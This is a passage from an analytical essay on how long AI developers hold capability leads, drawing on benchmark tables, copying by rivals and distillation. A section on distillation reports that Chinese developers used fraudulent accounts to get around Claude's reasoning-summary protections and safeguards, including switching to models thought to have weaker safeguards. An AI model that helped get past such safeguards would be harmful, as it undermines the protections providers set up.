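| Technology does not change in kind | Yes from about 2003 to 2022, less clearly since |

Google got ahead because of its technology. PageRank gave it better results when Yahoo had far more visitors, and click data, a larger index and good engineering then kept those results slightly better than Bing's. In a study by Klein and colleagues, raters preferred Google's results on average even when they didn't know which search engine had produced them, so Google's reputation isn't based only on branding.

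Distribution explains much of the size of Google's lead. It includes the default contracts, Chrome and Android, as well as users' inattention and unfamiliarity with Bing. In simulations by Allcott and colleagues, Google's share of the desktop market ranges from 50% to 89% depending on defaults and on what users know, while access to click data makes almost no difference.

The two kinds of cause are hard to separate over a longer period, because defaults brought in searches, and searches brought in data and advertising revenue. If another company had held the defaults since 2005, its search engine might be much better today. Simulations that start from the search engines of 2024 can't measure this effect.

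Distribution also did little to protect Yahoo, which had a larger audience than Google in 2000 but lost it to Google's better search engine within about three years. Microsoft's chat feature did not draw users from Google on that scale in 2023, perhaps because it improved on Google's results less than Google had improved on Yahoo's. By then Google also had its own browser and paid to be the default search engine on most phones, and it was able to add AI answers before many of its users had tried Microsoft's feature.

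## How long AI developers have held the lead since 2023

OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days after its release in March 2023, but later models have led for much less time. Epoch AI counted 17 such models up to June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, for 98 days from December 2024. Models also fall quickly in the rankings. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page, that model ranked second of the 151 models tracked when it came out in December 2025, but 44th of 242 within a year.

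These counts include every change in the top model, even when the same company made both models. That makes sense for a customer choosing a model, but it is a poor measure of whether a developer keeps its lead, because OpenAI often replaced its own model at the top.

### First place by company

The table counts only changes of lead from one company to another. It uses the scores Epoch AI published with its July 2026 analysis for the period up to December 2025, and the scores Epoch AI gave nearer the time for the period after that. The margin is the new leader's advantage in index points over the best earlier model.

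| First place from | Company | Model | Margin | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | – | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 1.0 | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.7 | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 6.6 | 194 |
| 25 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 22 |
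| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 2.2 | 216 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.3 | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 | 86 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 67 |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | Near tie by 17 November |

First place passed between companies 11 times in less than four years. OpenAI held it on 79% of the days up to 5 December 2026, Anthropic on 17% and Google on 3%, if the near tie since November counts as Anthropic's. OpenAI's periods in first place typically lasted about six months, while its rivals' lasted about six weeks.

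Some of these periods are doubtful because Epoch AI's scores change as new results come in. In June 2026, Fable 5 was one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro on the index, ProPakistani reported. GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points in the July data, and Fable 5 was ahead again by 0.8 in the September data. If the July order is right, Anthropic led only from 2 September, when it launched Fable 5.1 (李, 2026, *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day. Anthropic had also suspended access to Fable 5 for part of the summer.

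Google's second lead is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's data from December 2025 put Gemini 3 Pro two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but later versions of the index put OpenAI in front. On the earlier scores, Google would have led for about 11 weeks instead of three. OpenAI's share of days in first place ranges from about 75% to 86%, depending on which versions one uses.

### What release timing alone would produce

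First place can pass between equally good developers just because they release models at different times. If three developers each release a model every six months, staggered two months apart, and all improve by 14 points a year, each new model takes first place by 2.3 points and keeps it for two months.

The real median of seven weeks is close to that, and most of the margins were just as small. Only o1-mini and Fable 5.2 took first place from another company by clearly more than three points, the usual error for a recent model. Epoch AI's count has no minimum margin, so half a point is enough to make a new leader.

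The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes models' shorter stays in first place as partly a sign of fiercer competition. More frequent releases would have shortened those stays sharply even if the gap between developers had stayed the same. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that leading models came out 213 days apart on average before September 2024 and 120 days apart in the following period. Since late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have released a leading model every 51 days on average.

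The benchmark does much worse at predicting who leads. Three equal developers would each be first a third of the time, but OpenAI was first far more often. Part of the reason may be that it released more models. If one developer released a model every two months and two equally good rivals did so every six, the first developer could lead about two-thirds of the time. OpenAI has led 72% of the time since Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long run, which is close to that, so its time in first place is weak evidence that its models were better.

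A comparison on release day is more informative, because it gives each company the benefit of its newest model. If the developers were equal, every new flagship would take first place on release. Between October 2024 and May 2026, Anthropic released a new best model nine times, and each time another company's model had a higher score by the end of the day. The gap ranged from 0.3 points to about four. It was smallest in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 beat every earlier model but OpenAI released the slightly stronger GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day. Any one of these gaps could be noise, but nine in a row are hard to explain by timing. Anthropic seems to have been behind on this index for most of that period.

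That conclusion depends somewhat on what the index measures. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models on one coding test and one science test. On average, Anthropic's models were better at coding than their science scores would predict, while Google's were relatively better at science. An index that gave more weight to coding might have put Anthropic first sooner.

OpenAI set several of its records with its expensive Pro versions, which use more computing power for each answer. Without them, Anthropic would have led narrowly for a week in April 2026, and Fable 5 would have been 2.4 points ahead at its release in June instead of roughly level.

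The same scores show little sign that leads compound. A compounding lead would grow over time, at least on average. OpenAI led Anthropic by 8.4 points when o1 came out in December 2024, and in August 2025 GPT-5 led the best rival model, xAI's Grok 4, by 2.9 points. OpenAI's lead had shrunk to 0.3 points by February 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro widened it to 5.0 points in April, but it was gone by summer.

### Who stayed near the front

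First place is a narrow measure, so the next table shows how far each company's highest-scoring model trailed the leader on six dates. The last row uses the September 2026 version of the index, and the others use the July version.

| Date | Leading model | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | GPT-4 | 0 | 6.5 | 9.1 | 12.6 | 9.0 |
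| 1 August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 | 0 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 February 2025 | o1 | 0 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 13.8 | 3.0 |
| 1 May 2025 | o3 | 0 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 14.1 | 7.4 |
| 1 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 0 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 21.7 | 8.1 |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 5.2 |

OpenAI is the only company that was close to the front on every date. Its record is the best evidence that an AI developer can hold a lasting position, though staying in the leading group is much less than widening a lead.

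Google began the period far behind. It matched GPT-4's score only in May 2024, 14 months after OpenAI released it. Google then caught up faster. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 just over three months after o1's release, and Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 after about the same interval. In 2026 Google fell behind again, by five points. In November, Kan and colleagues called its latest model, Gemini 4 Neon, an impressive improvement but still thought it overrated.

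Anthropic led twice in 2024 and then fell behind when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. While OpenAI and Google competed for first place on reasoning tests, as Cloutier and colleagues describe, Anthropic concentrated on making Claude the standard tool for writing software. In May 2025 it released Claude Code, a program that lets the model edit and run code by itself, to the general public. Anthropic was still five points behind on the index at the end of 2025 but was back in first place by summer 2026.

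Meta's position was the most erratic. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was only a point behind the leader, and anyone could download it. Llama 4 came out in April 2025 almost 12 points behind. After that failure, Meta reorganised its research under a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and published no competitive model for a year. Its next model, Muse Spark, was 3.3 points behind the leader when it appeared in April 2026. By September, Meta was near the front in at least one area. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-6 Astra both scored roughly 67 points on an index of coding agents, against 70 for Fable 5.1.

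A company with enough money and computing power can lose its place in the leading group and return within about a year. Meta could pay to start over, but this record provides little evidence about whether a smaller company could do the same.

### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The shortest lag seems to have followed OpenAI's first reasoning models, which DeepSeek-R1 passed after a little over four months. The longest appears to have followed GPT-4, whose level Chinese models did not approach until May 2024.

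The lag has not changed much since then. In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max reached a level that the best American models had passed six months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released between mid-June and late August, was probably only four or five months behind. That estimate relies on scores from two versions of the index, so it could easily be off by a month.

The best open-weight models come mostly from the same Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates that these models have lagged closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with its estimate of three months for 2025. It also puts the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month and 8-point figures are hard to reconcile, because OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

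The individual scores also suggest a lag longer than four months. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, reached a level that closed models had passed five months earlier. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June, was seven months behind. Epoch AI may count a near match as catching up, which would give a shorter lag. I estimate the typical lag at five or six months, possibly longer, because makers of open-weight models seem to tune more heavily for benchmarks.

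Whatever its exact size, the gap between the leaders and Chinese and open-weight developers seems to have settled. These developers improve about as fast as the leaders, and every few months they reach a level the leaders have already passed.

### Whether reasoning models and agents reset the order

A lead should last longer if the technology doesn't change in kind (the fifth condition). AI has changed in kind twice since GPT-4. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and during 2025 developers turned models into agents, which carry out long tasks using a computer's tools.

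Reasoning models changed what it took to be at the frontier. The best score on the index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. The older approach of training ever larger models lost much of its value. GPT-4.5, the largest model in OpenAI's GPT series, came out in February 2025 and scored five points below o1, which had come out two months earlier.

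The shift to reasoning models hurt Meta badly. Llama 4 did not reason at length before answering, and on its release it trailed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the best reasoning model, by almost 12 points. It also trailed GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning model, by 4.6 points. The shift to reasoning therefore accounts for roughly seven of the 12 points, and the rest is because Llama 4 was weak even among non-reasoning models.

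The same change restored OpenAI's lead. Anthropic held first place until the day OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, and OpenAI then led for more than six months. OpenAI knew about the change before its rivals because it was making the change itself. In early lithography, by contrast, each new kind of machine ruined the firm that had dominated the previous kind.

The period of AI agents, which Cloutier and colleagues date from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, favoured a different company, Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests, but they thought Anthropic offered the better product because it had a better harness, the software that gives a model tools and keeps it on task. OpenAI's harness was still crude, and the company was busy with side projects such as a web browser. This looks a little like Kasper's failure with its proximity aligner, where the parts were good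 but hard to make work together. Unlike Kasper, which never recovered, OpenAI recovered within months.

Cloutier and colleagues think gaps in AI open and close in cycles. One company finds an important new method and jumps ahead. The others work out the method, copy it and catch up. The cycle starts again when somebody finds the next method. To measure this, the researchers compared open and closed models on a separate set of tests for each period, because tests from one period tend to be too easy for the models of the next.

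| Period | Closed model to match | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

One analysis concludes that the time needed to catch up has halved with each period. The starting gap also shrank, from 35.8 points on the analysis's scale between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 to 12.1 between o1-preview and the first version of DeepSeek-R1.

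The general pattern seems right to me, but the halving rests on three periods defined after the fact, and matching GPT-5.2 took closer to 70% of the previous time than half. The measure also covers only the time until an open model matches the *first* closed model of a period. By the time Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5, closed models had improved further, and Kimi K2.6 was 6.5 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index. Open models now catch up with a fixed target much faster, but their distance from the frontier has shrunk far less.

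If the cycles are real, the fifth condition needs a qualification. A change in kind ends the old advantage but gives a new one to whoever makes the change, who could be the current leader. A company could therefore stay ahead for years by starting each new period itself. OpenAI started the reasoning period and Anthropic started the agentic one, so no company has yet started two in a row. Two changes are too few to tell whether the next is more likely to come from a leader or a challenger.

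### What public scores miss

A developer's best unreleased model may be months ahead of anything on sale. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. OpenAI therefore had a model of that quality for about 19 months before any rival offered one to the public, although rivals also had unreleased models during that time.

Anthropic may have had a hidden lead of this kind in early 2026. Cloutier and colleagues suppose that Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, finished training in mid-February, 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5. In April, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic announced that partner organisations were already using a preview of Mythos to find security flaws. OpenAI led the public index throughout those months. If the February date is right, Anthropic had something close to a 161-point model when the best released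 model scored 156. OpenAI was presumably well advanced with GPT-5.5 by then, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic was ahead, but it makes the public ranking for that spring much less reliable.

Safety decisions can also affect when a lead appears to change, which makes it harder to tell whether a developer is slower or more cautious. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, after it fell short in alignment tests. If OpenAI had released it, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 might have won by less than five points on 9 November, or not at all.

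Benchmark tuning distorts scores in the other direction, making models look better than they are. Kimi K3 may beat Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, yet they still prefer Fable 5 for their own work. They suggest that developers can raise a score on a public test by training on many similar tasks. To limit this, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private tests in the September update of its Intelligence Index. It also dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the best models had reached the ceiling. Coding tests have a similar problem. Amin found the five best coding models within 1.3 points of each other, but noted that developers had reported most of the scores themselves.

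The developer in first place can differ between indexes. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored two points above Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index. But it scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, the same as OpenAI's previous flagship and five points below Fable 5.1, so OpenAI did not regain first place in September on that index. The exact number of days a developer led depends on the index and version used, but the broad findings that OpenAI was usually near the front and that Anthropic caught up with it in 2026 don't depend on a single version of one index.

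### Whether lasting leads are an illusion

Some people conclude from records like this that no lasting lead in AI is possible. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) makes this argument about countries. Many politicians and companies want to relax safety rules so that their country can stay ahead, but Abiri thinks any advantage gained this way would be brief because AI is software and spreads quickly. His main evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He argues that an advantage that disappears within months is not worth a permanent loss of safety.

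The gap did shrink over Abiri's 13 months. It also shrank on Epoch AI's index, from 9.0 points in January 2024 to 3.0 in February 2025. But February 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, was a low point. By May the gap was back above seven points, and at the start of 2026 it was about eight, nearly as wide as two years earlier. Abiri's data cover only the narrowing half of one cycle, so they can't show the longer-term trend.

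Percentages also exaggerate how complete the catch-up was. A 2% gap in test scores is a poor measure of the difference between models if the scale has no natural zero or the best models are close to its ceiling. A lag in months is easier to interpret, and it has stayed at around half a year.

The evidence supports a weaker version of Abiri's claim. No developer has been alone at a given level of capability for much more than a year, and since 2025 the nearest rival has usually caught up within a few months. A government that expected deregulation to produce a permanent technological advantage would probably be disappointed. But every developer in first place since 2023 has been American, so a country can stay ahead for years if its developers keep making new advances, even though rivals soon match each one. A lead of a few months would also matter more if AI made research much faster, because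 a developer could do more in that time.

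## How quickly rivals copy the leader in AI

A lead lasts longer if copying is slow. Since 2025, rivals have usually matched each new level of capability within months, but they may have done much of that work independently, so release dates alone can't show how fast they copy. For example, in February 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and many people called it a cut-price alternative. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* notes that nobody has suggested GLM-5 borrowed from Opus. Z.ai could hardly have trained a large model in a week, so it must have started long before Opus 4.6 came out.

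### Papers, staff and stolen files

Every rival can learn a new method the day a paper describing it is published. But the paper usually leaves out the training data and the many small engineering decisions that make the method work, so followers still have to run their own experiments. Leaders can also use methods that followers publish. DeepSeek published GRPO, a way of doing reinforcement learning with less compute, and larger developers can use it on far more chips than DeepSeek has.

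Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that papers omit, such as which promising ideas failed. This can save the new employer months of work, although the company still needs its own data, software and compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that people move both to and from the leading companies. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but the leaders can usually pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

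A rival that stole a model's weights (the numbers set during training) would have the whole model and could run it with enough chips. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them publicly. Stealing other kinds of files would help a rival less. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking files about the company's AI chips and data centres, which could help a rival build computing capacity but not copy a model.

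A rival that stole the leader's best model weights would close the gap immediately, but it would still lack the staff and methods that produced them. The gap would open again if the leader still improved faster.

### AlphaFold 2 and o1

Sometimes a rival learns little more than that something is possible. That is still valuable, because it can then spend money on the problem without fearing that there is no solution.

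AlphaFold 2, from Google's DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. After DeepMind showed its results in late 2020, a small academic team took about seven months to build a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design but not its exact architecture or training methods, which DeepMind published on the same day as RoseTTAFold's paper. On a standard measure of prediction accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%, by Epoch AI's reading of a published chart. RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much computing as AlphaFold 2.

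Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. Google released an experimental reasoning model that December, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic followed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though the figure for o1 is largely a guess.

The same essay repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the basic method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, working out the idea took less than a tenth of the five months before Anthropic sold a reasoning model. The rest of the time presumably went into data, larger training runs and testing. These intervals also understate OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI had o1 working before announcing it.

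Rivals could copy reasoning models quickly partly because they could add reasoning to models they had already pretrained. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that much recent progress comes from such later stages of training, which a rival can repeat without pretraining a new model. A new method of pretraining would probably take longer to copy. Epoch AI gives three months as a plausible length for a new training run, so a follower that understood the method on release day would still be at least that far behind.

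### Why training on a leader's outputs saves compute

Distillation is training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The term originally meant copying the stronger model's full set of probabilities for each next word. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal these probabilities, so rivals train on the text alone.

Developers that train on a stronger model's solutions save compute partly by skipping failed attempts. In reinforcement learning, a weak model rarely solves hard problems, so it has few successes to learn from. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries, its developer must run about a thousand attempts for each success. A stronger model may solve the problem on the first try. If training on such solutions raises the weak model's success rate to one in ten, each further success takes only about ten attempts.

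Distillation also lets a company that is short of chips use the leader's chips indirectly. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls it a shortcut to more compute that a company can pay for as it goes. Evading a ban on using an American model is also much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips.

Epoch AI estimates, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability several-fold. Part of the evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1's outputs to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table shows their scores on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and a science test (GPQA Diamond). Size is the number of parameters, in billions, that a model uses for each word.

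| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach the same score severalfold on GPQA Diamond and more than a hundredfold on MATH. A difference this large suggests that neither test is a good guide to general capability. The smaller models' scores also drop much more on science than on MATH.

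Broader tests suggest a smaller saving. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one of the methods used, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. However, savings in text or model size don't translate directly into savings in compute.

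Epoch AI says that distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, and that a developer that distills a rival's model still has to do its own reinforcement learning. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects that reinforcement learning at scale requires a model to learn from its own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. Generating those attempts accounts for most of the cost.

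### Anthropic's accusations against Chinese developers

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the three companies allegedly used resellers. They mainly wanted examples of reasoning, coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so a rival can start collecting data from a new model within a day.

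By September 2026, Anthropic had traced further campaigns to seven Chinese developers (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). The table compares the number of exchanges Anthropic reported in February and September.

| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
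| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude. The figures cover different periods and uses. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers, while Z.ai mostly used Claude to clean up data it had already collected.

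Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and similar evidence, but it is not neutral, because it competes with them and supports restrictions on selling them chips. Around the time of R1's release, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning, according to Interconnects. OpenAI was slower to accuse the makers of newer Chinese models. In July 2026 its co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

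The accused companies have said less than their government. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper covered an earlier accusation in June in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). It also did not immediately respond to the September figures, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce denied similar American accusations in July and added that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). It again dismissed the charges as baseless in September, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

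The ministry also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to depend on them. This is a reasonable argument against copying of the latest American models, but a developer could still have trained on earlier ones.

### How much distillation has helped

American security agencies think distillation has helped Chinese developers a great deal. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory that calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy and says it has greatly shortened their development times. But the advisory doesn't estimate how much time they saved, and some of its details look wrong. For instance, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

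The advisory also claims that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July 2026, about five weeks after Fable 5. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 probably came out too late to have any effect. The timing supports this view, since five weeks is little time to collect data, train on it and finish a model. Earlier Claude models could have contributed much more.

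Lambert considers distillation most useful for getting started in an unfamiliar area. A developer collects a frontier model's answers to a set of problems and trains its own model on them, but still has much work left, including filtering more data and running extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. The strongest model isn't always the best one to learn from, and training on the wrong model's answers can make the developer's model worse.

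The number of exchanges is a crude measure of the benefit. In February, Lambert thought MiniMax's 13 million could noticeably improve a model but dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 as negligible. At his estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per exchange, DeepSeek's total is 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1 into the smaller models. So 150,000 exchanges might have served a narrow purpose, even if they did little for DeepSeek's largest model. Anthropic's experiments also produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the later campaigns collected.

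ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of distillation have since overtaken ByteDance. This fits the view that distillation helps, especially as ByteDance had more money than most of them. But ByteDance is a single company, and it may have fallen behind for other reasons.

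Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that training on a frontier model's outputs gives developers a good start on reasoning, but doubts that losing access to them would slow Chinese developers massively. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly expects a temporary setback, worse for independent developers than for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Distillation probably saves followers time and money, but it is probably not the main reason they keep up.

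### Whether copying can offset a tenfold compute gap

Copying shrinks a lead only if it helps followers more than it helps the leader. Epoch AI gives the example of developers with a tenth of the leader's compute. If a new method makes everyone's training twice as efficient, the leader still has ten times as much effective compute as they do.

Papers and staff moves largely fail to narrow the gap, because leaders benefit from them too. One study that Epoch AI cites found that when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by only 2% to 3%. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy the leaders' results.

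Distillation favours followers more clearly, because the leader has no stronger rival to learn from. American companies also learn from Chinese models, but the known examples aren't leaders. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, and that Cursor used Kimi to help build a coding agent.

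Epoch AI concludes that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but probably doesn't close it. The remaining gap can be fairly small in time. For example, if distillation makes a follower's compute four times as effective, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to 2.5-fold. If the leader's effective compute (its compute adjusted for better methods) grows tenfold a year, the follower's lag then falls from twelve months to about five.

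The five-month estimate is close to the actual lag of Chinese and open-weight developers, but that doesn't confirm it, because the lag would be six months with no distillation if effective compute grew a hundredfold a year. The lag has also been steady. A follower stays the same number of months behind if its disadvantage after copying and the leader's pace both stay constant. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the compute gap hasn't changed much and that this is why the capability gap hasn't either.

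In April 2026 there were reasons to expect the compute gap to widen, because American companies were building enormous data centres while export controls limited China's access to chips. Yet between January and September the best Chinese model went from about eight points behind the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index to about five. Either copying and other improvements in efficiency made up for any extra American compute, or Chinese models had become better at benchmarks than at real work. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Moonshot admitted Kimi K3 had "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with the best American models.

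A rival with about as much compute as the leader is much better placed to catch up than one with far less, because copying the leader's methods does not have to make up for a large shortage of compute. Among the best-funded developers, the inventor of a new method may therefore have only a few months before a rival matches it, as when Google overtook OpenAI's o1.

### What leaders do to slow copying

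Leading developers publish less than they used to. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data and methods. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months. Chinese developers took longer to match GPT-4 than to match any later American model, and usually much longer. There is therefore little sign that secrecy has slowed them down, though they might have caught up even faster if the leaders had published everything.

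Anthropic and OpenAI cannot easily stop staff from joining rivals because they are based in California, where the law voids most noncompete agreements. Google DeepMind has more freedom to do so in London, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that some of its staff there had signed noncompetes lasting up to a year. Much of a researcher's knowledge would be obsolete after a year.

Hiding a model's reasoning makes its outputs less useful for distillation. Lambert explains that answers alone are very hard to train on. Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, probably to hinder distillation, and Claude now gives only a summary of its reasoning. But Anthropic found that several developers had got around its protections. One made more than 12,000 attempts, most of which failed, and then ran a larger campaign using the methods that had worked.

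Anthropic blocks suspicious requests, bans accounts and asks some users to prove their identity. When it banned nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group of accounts. The alleged volume of distillation rose steeply between February and September despite these measures, though better detection may account for some of the increase. In an advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data they collect less valuable.

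Limiting who can use a model seems to work better. Anthropic observed no distillation attempts on its restricted Mythos models. Z.ai tried to learn cybersecurity skills from Fable, which is generally available but has strong cybersecurity safeguards. It eventually gave up, and its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

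Even so, Anthropic warned in late September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos in hacking ability, according to Ruberry. That was less than six months after Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos. Restricting Mythos therefore didn't keep its capabilities from rivals for long, perhaps because Z.ai could learn from another company's model. Good open-weight models weaken such restrictions further, since anyone can train on their outputs without permission.

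A leader could further limit distillation by offering its best models only inside its own products. According to Interconnects, no leading developer is likely to risk this, because other companies pay to build on these models. Longpre thinks it may be impossible to prevent distillation entirely while developers keep releasing models at all.

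## Whether compute, revenue and customers protect the leading developer

A leading developer whose methods spread quickly could still stay ahead by outspending its rivals, or by keeping its customers after rivals catch up. Neither protection has been reliable so far. Anthropic began 2026 with about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power and much less revenue, but by the third quarter it was earning more than OpenAI.

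### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The unit is the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The table converts each developer's shortfall into time, assuming compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. The last column repeats how far each developer was from the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) eight months later.

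| Developer | H100 equivalents (90% range) | Months behind OpenAI in compute | ECI points behind, September 2026 |
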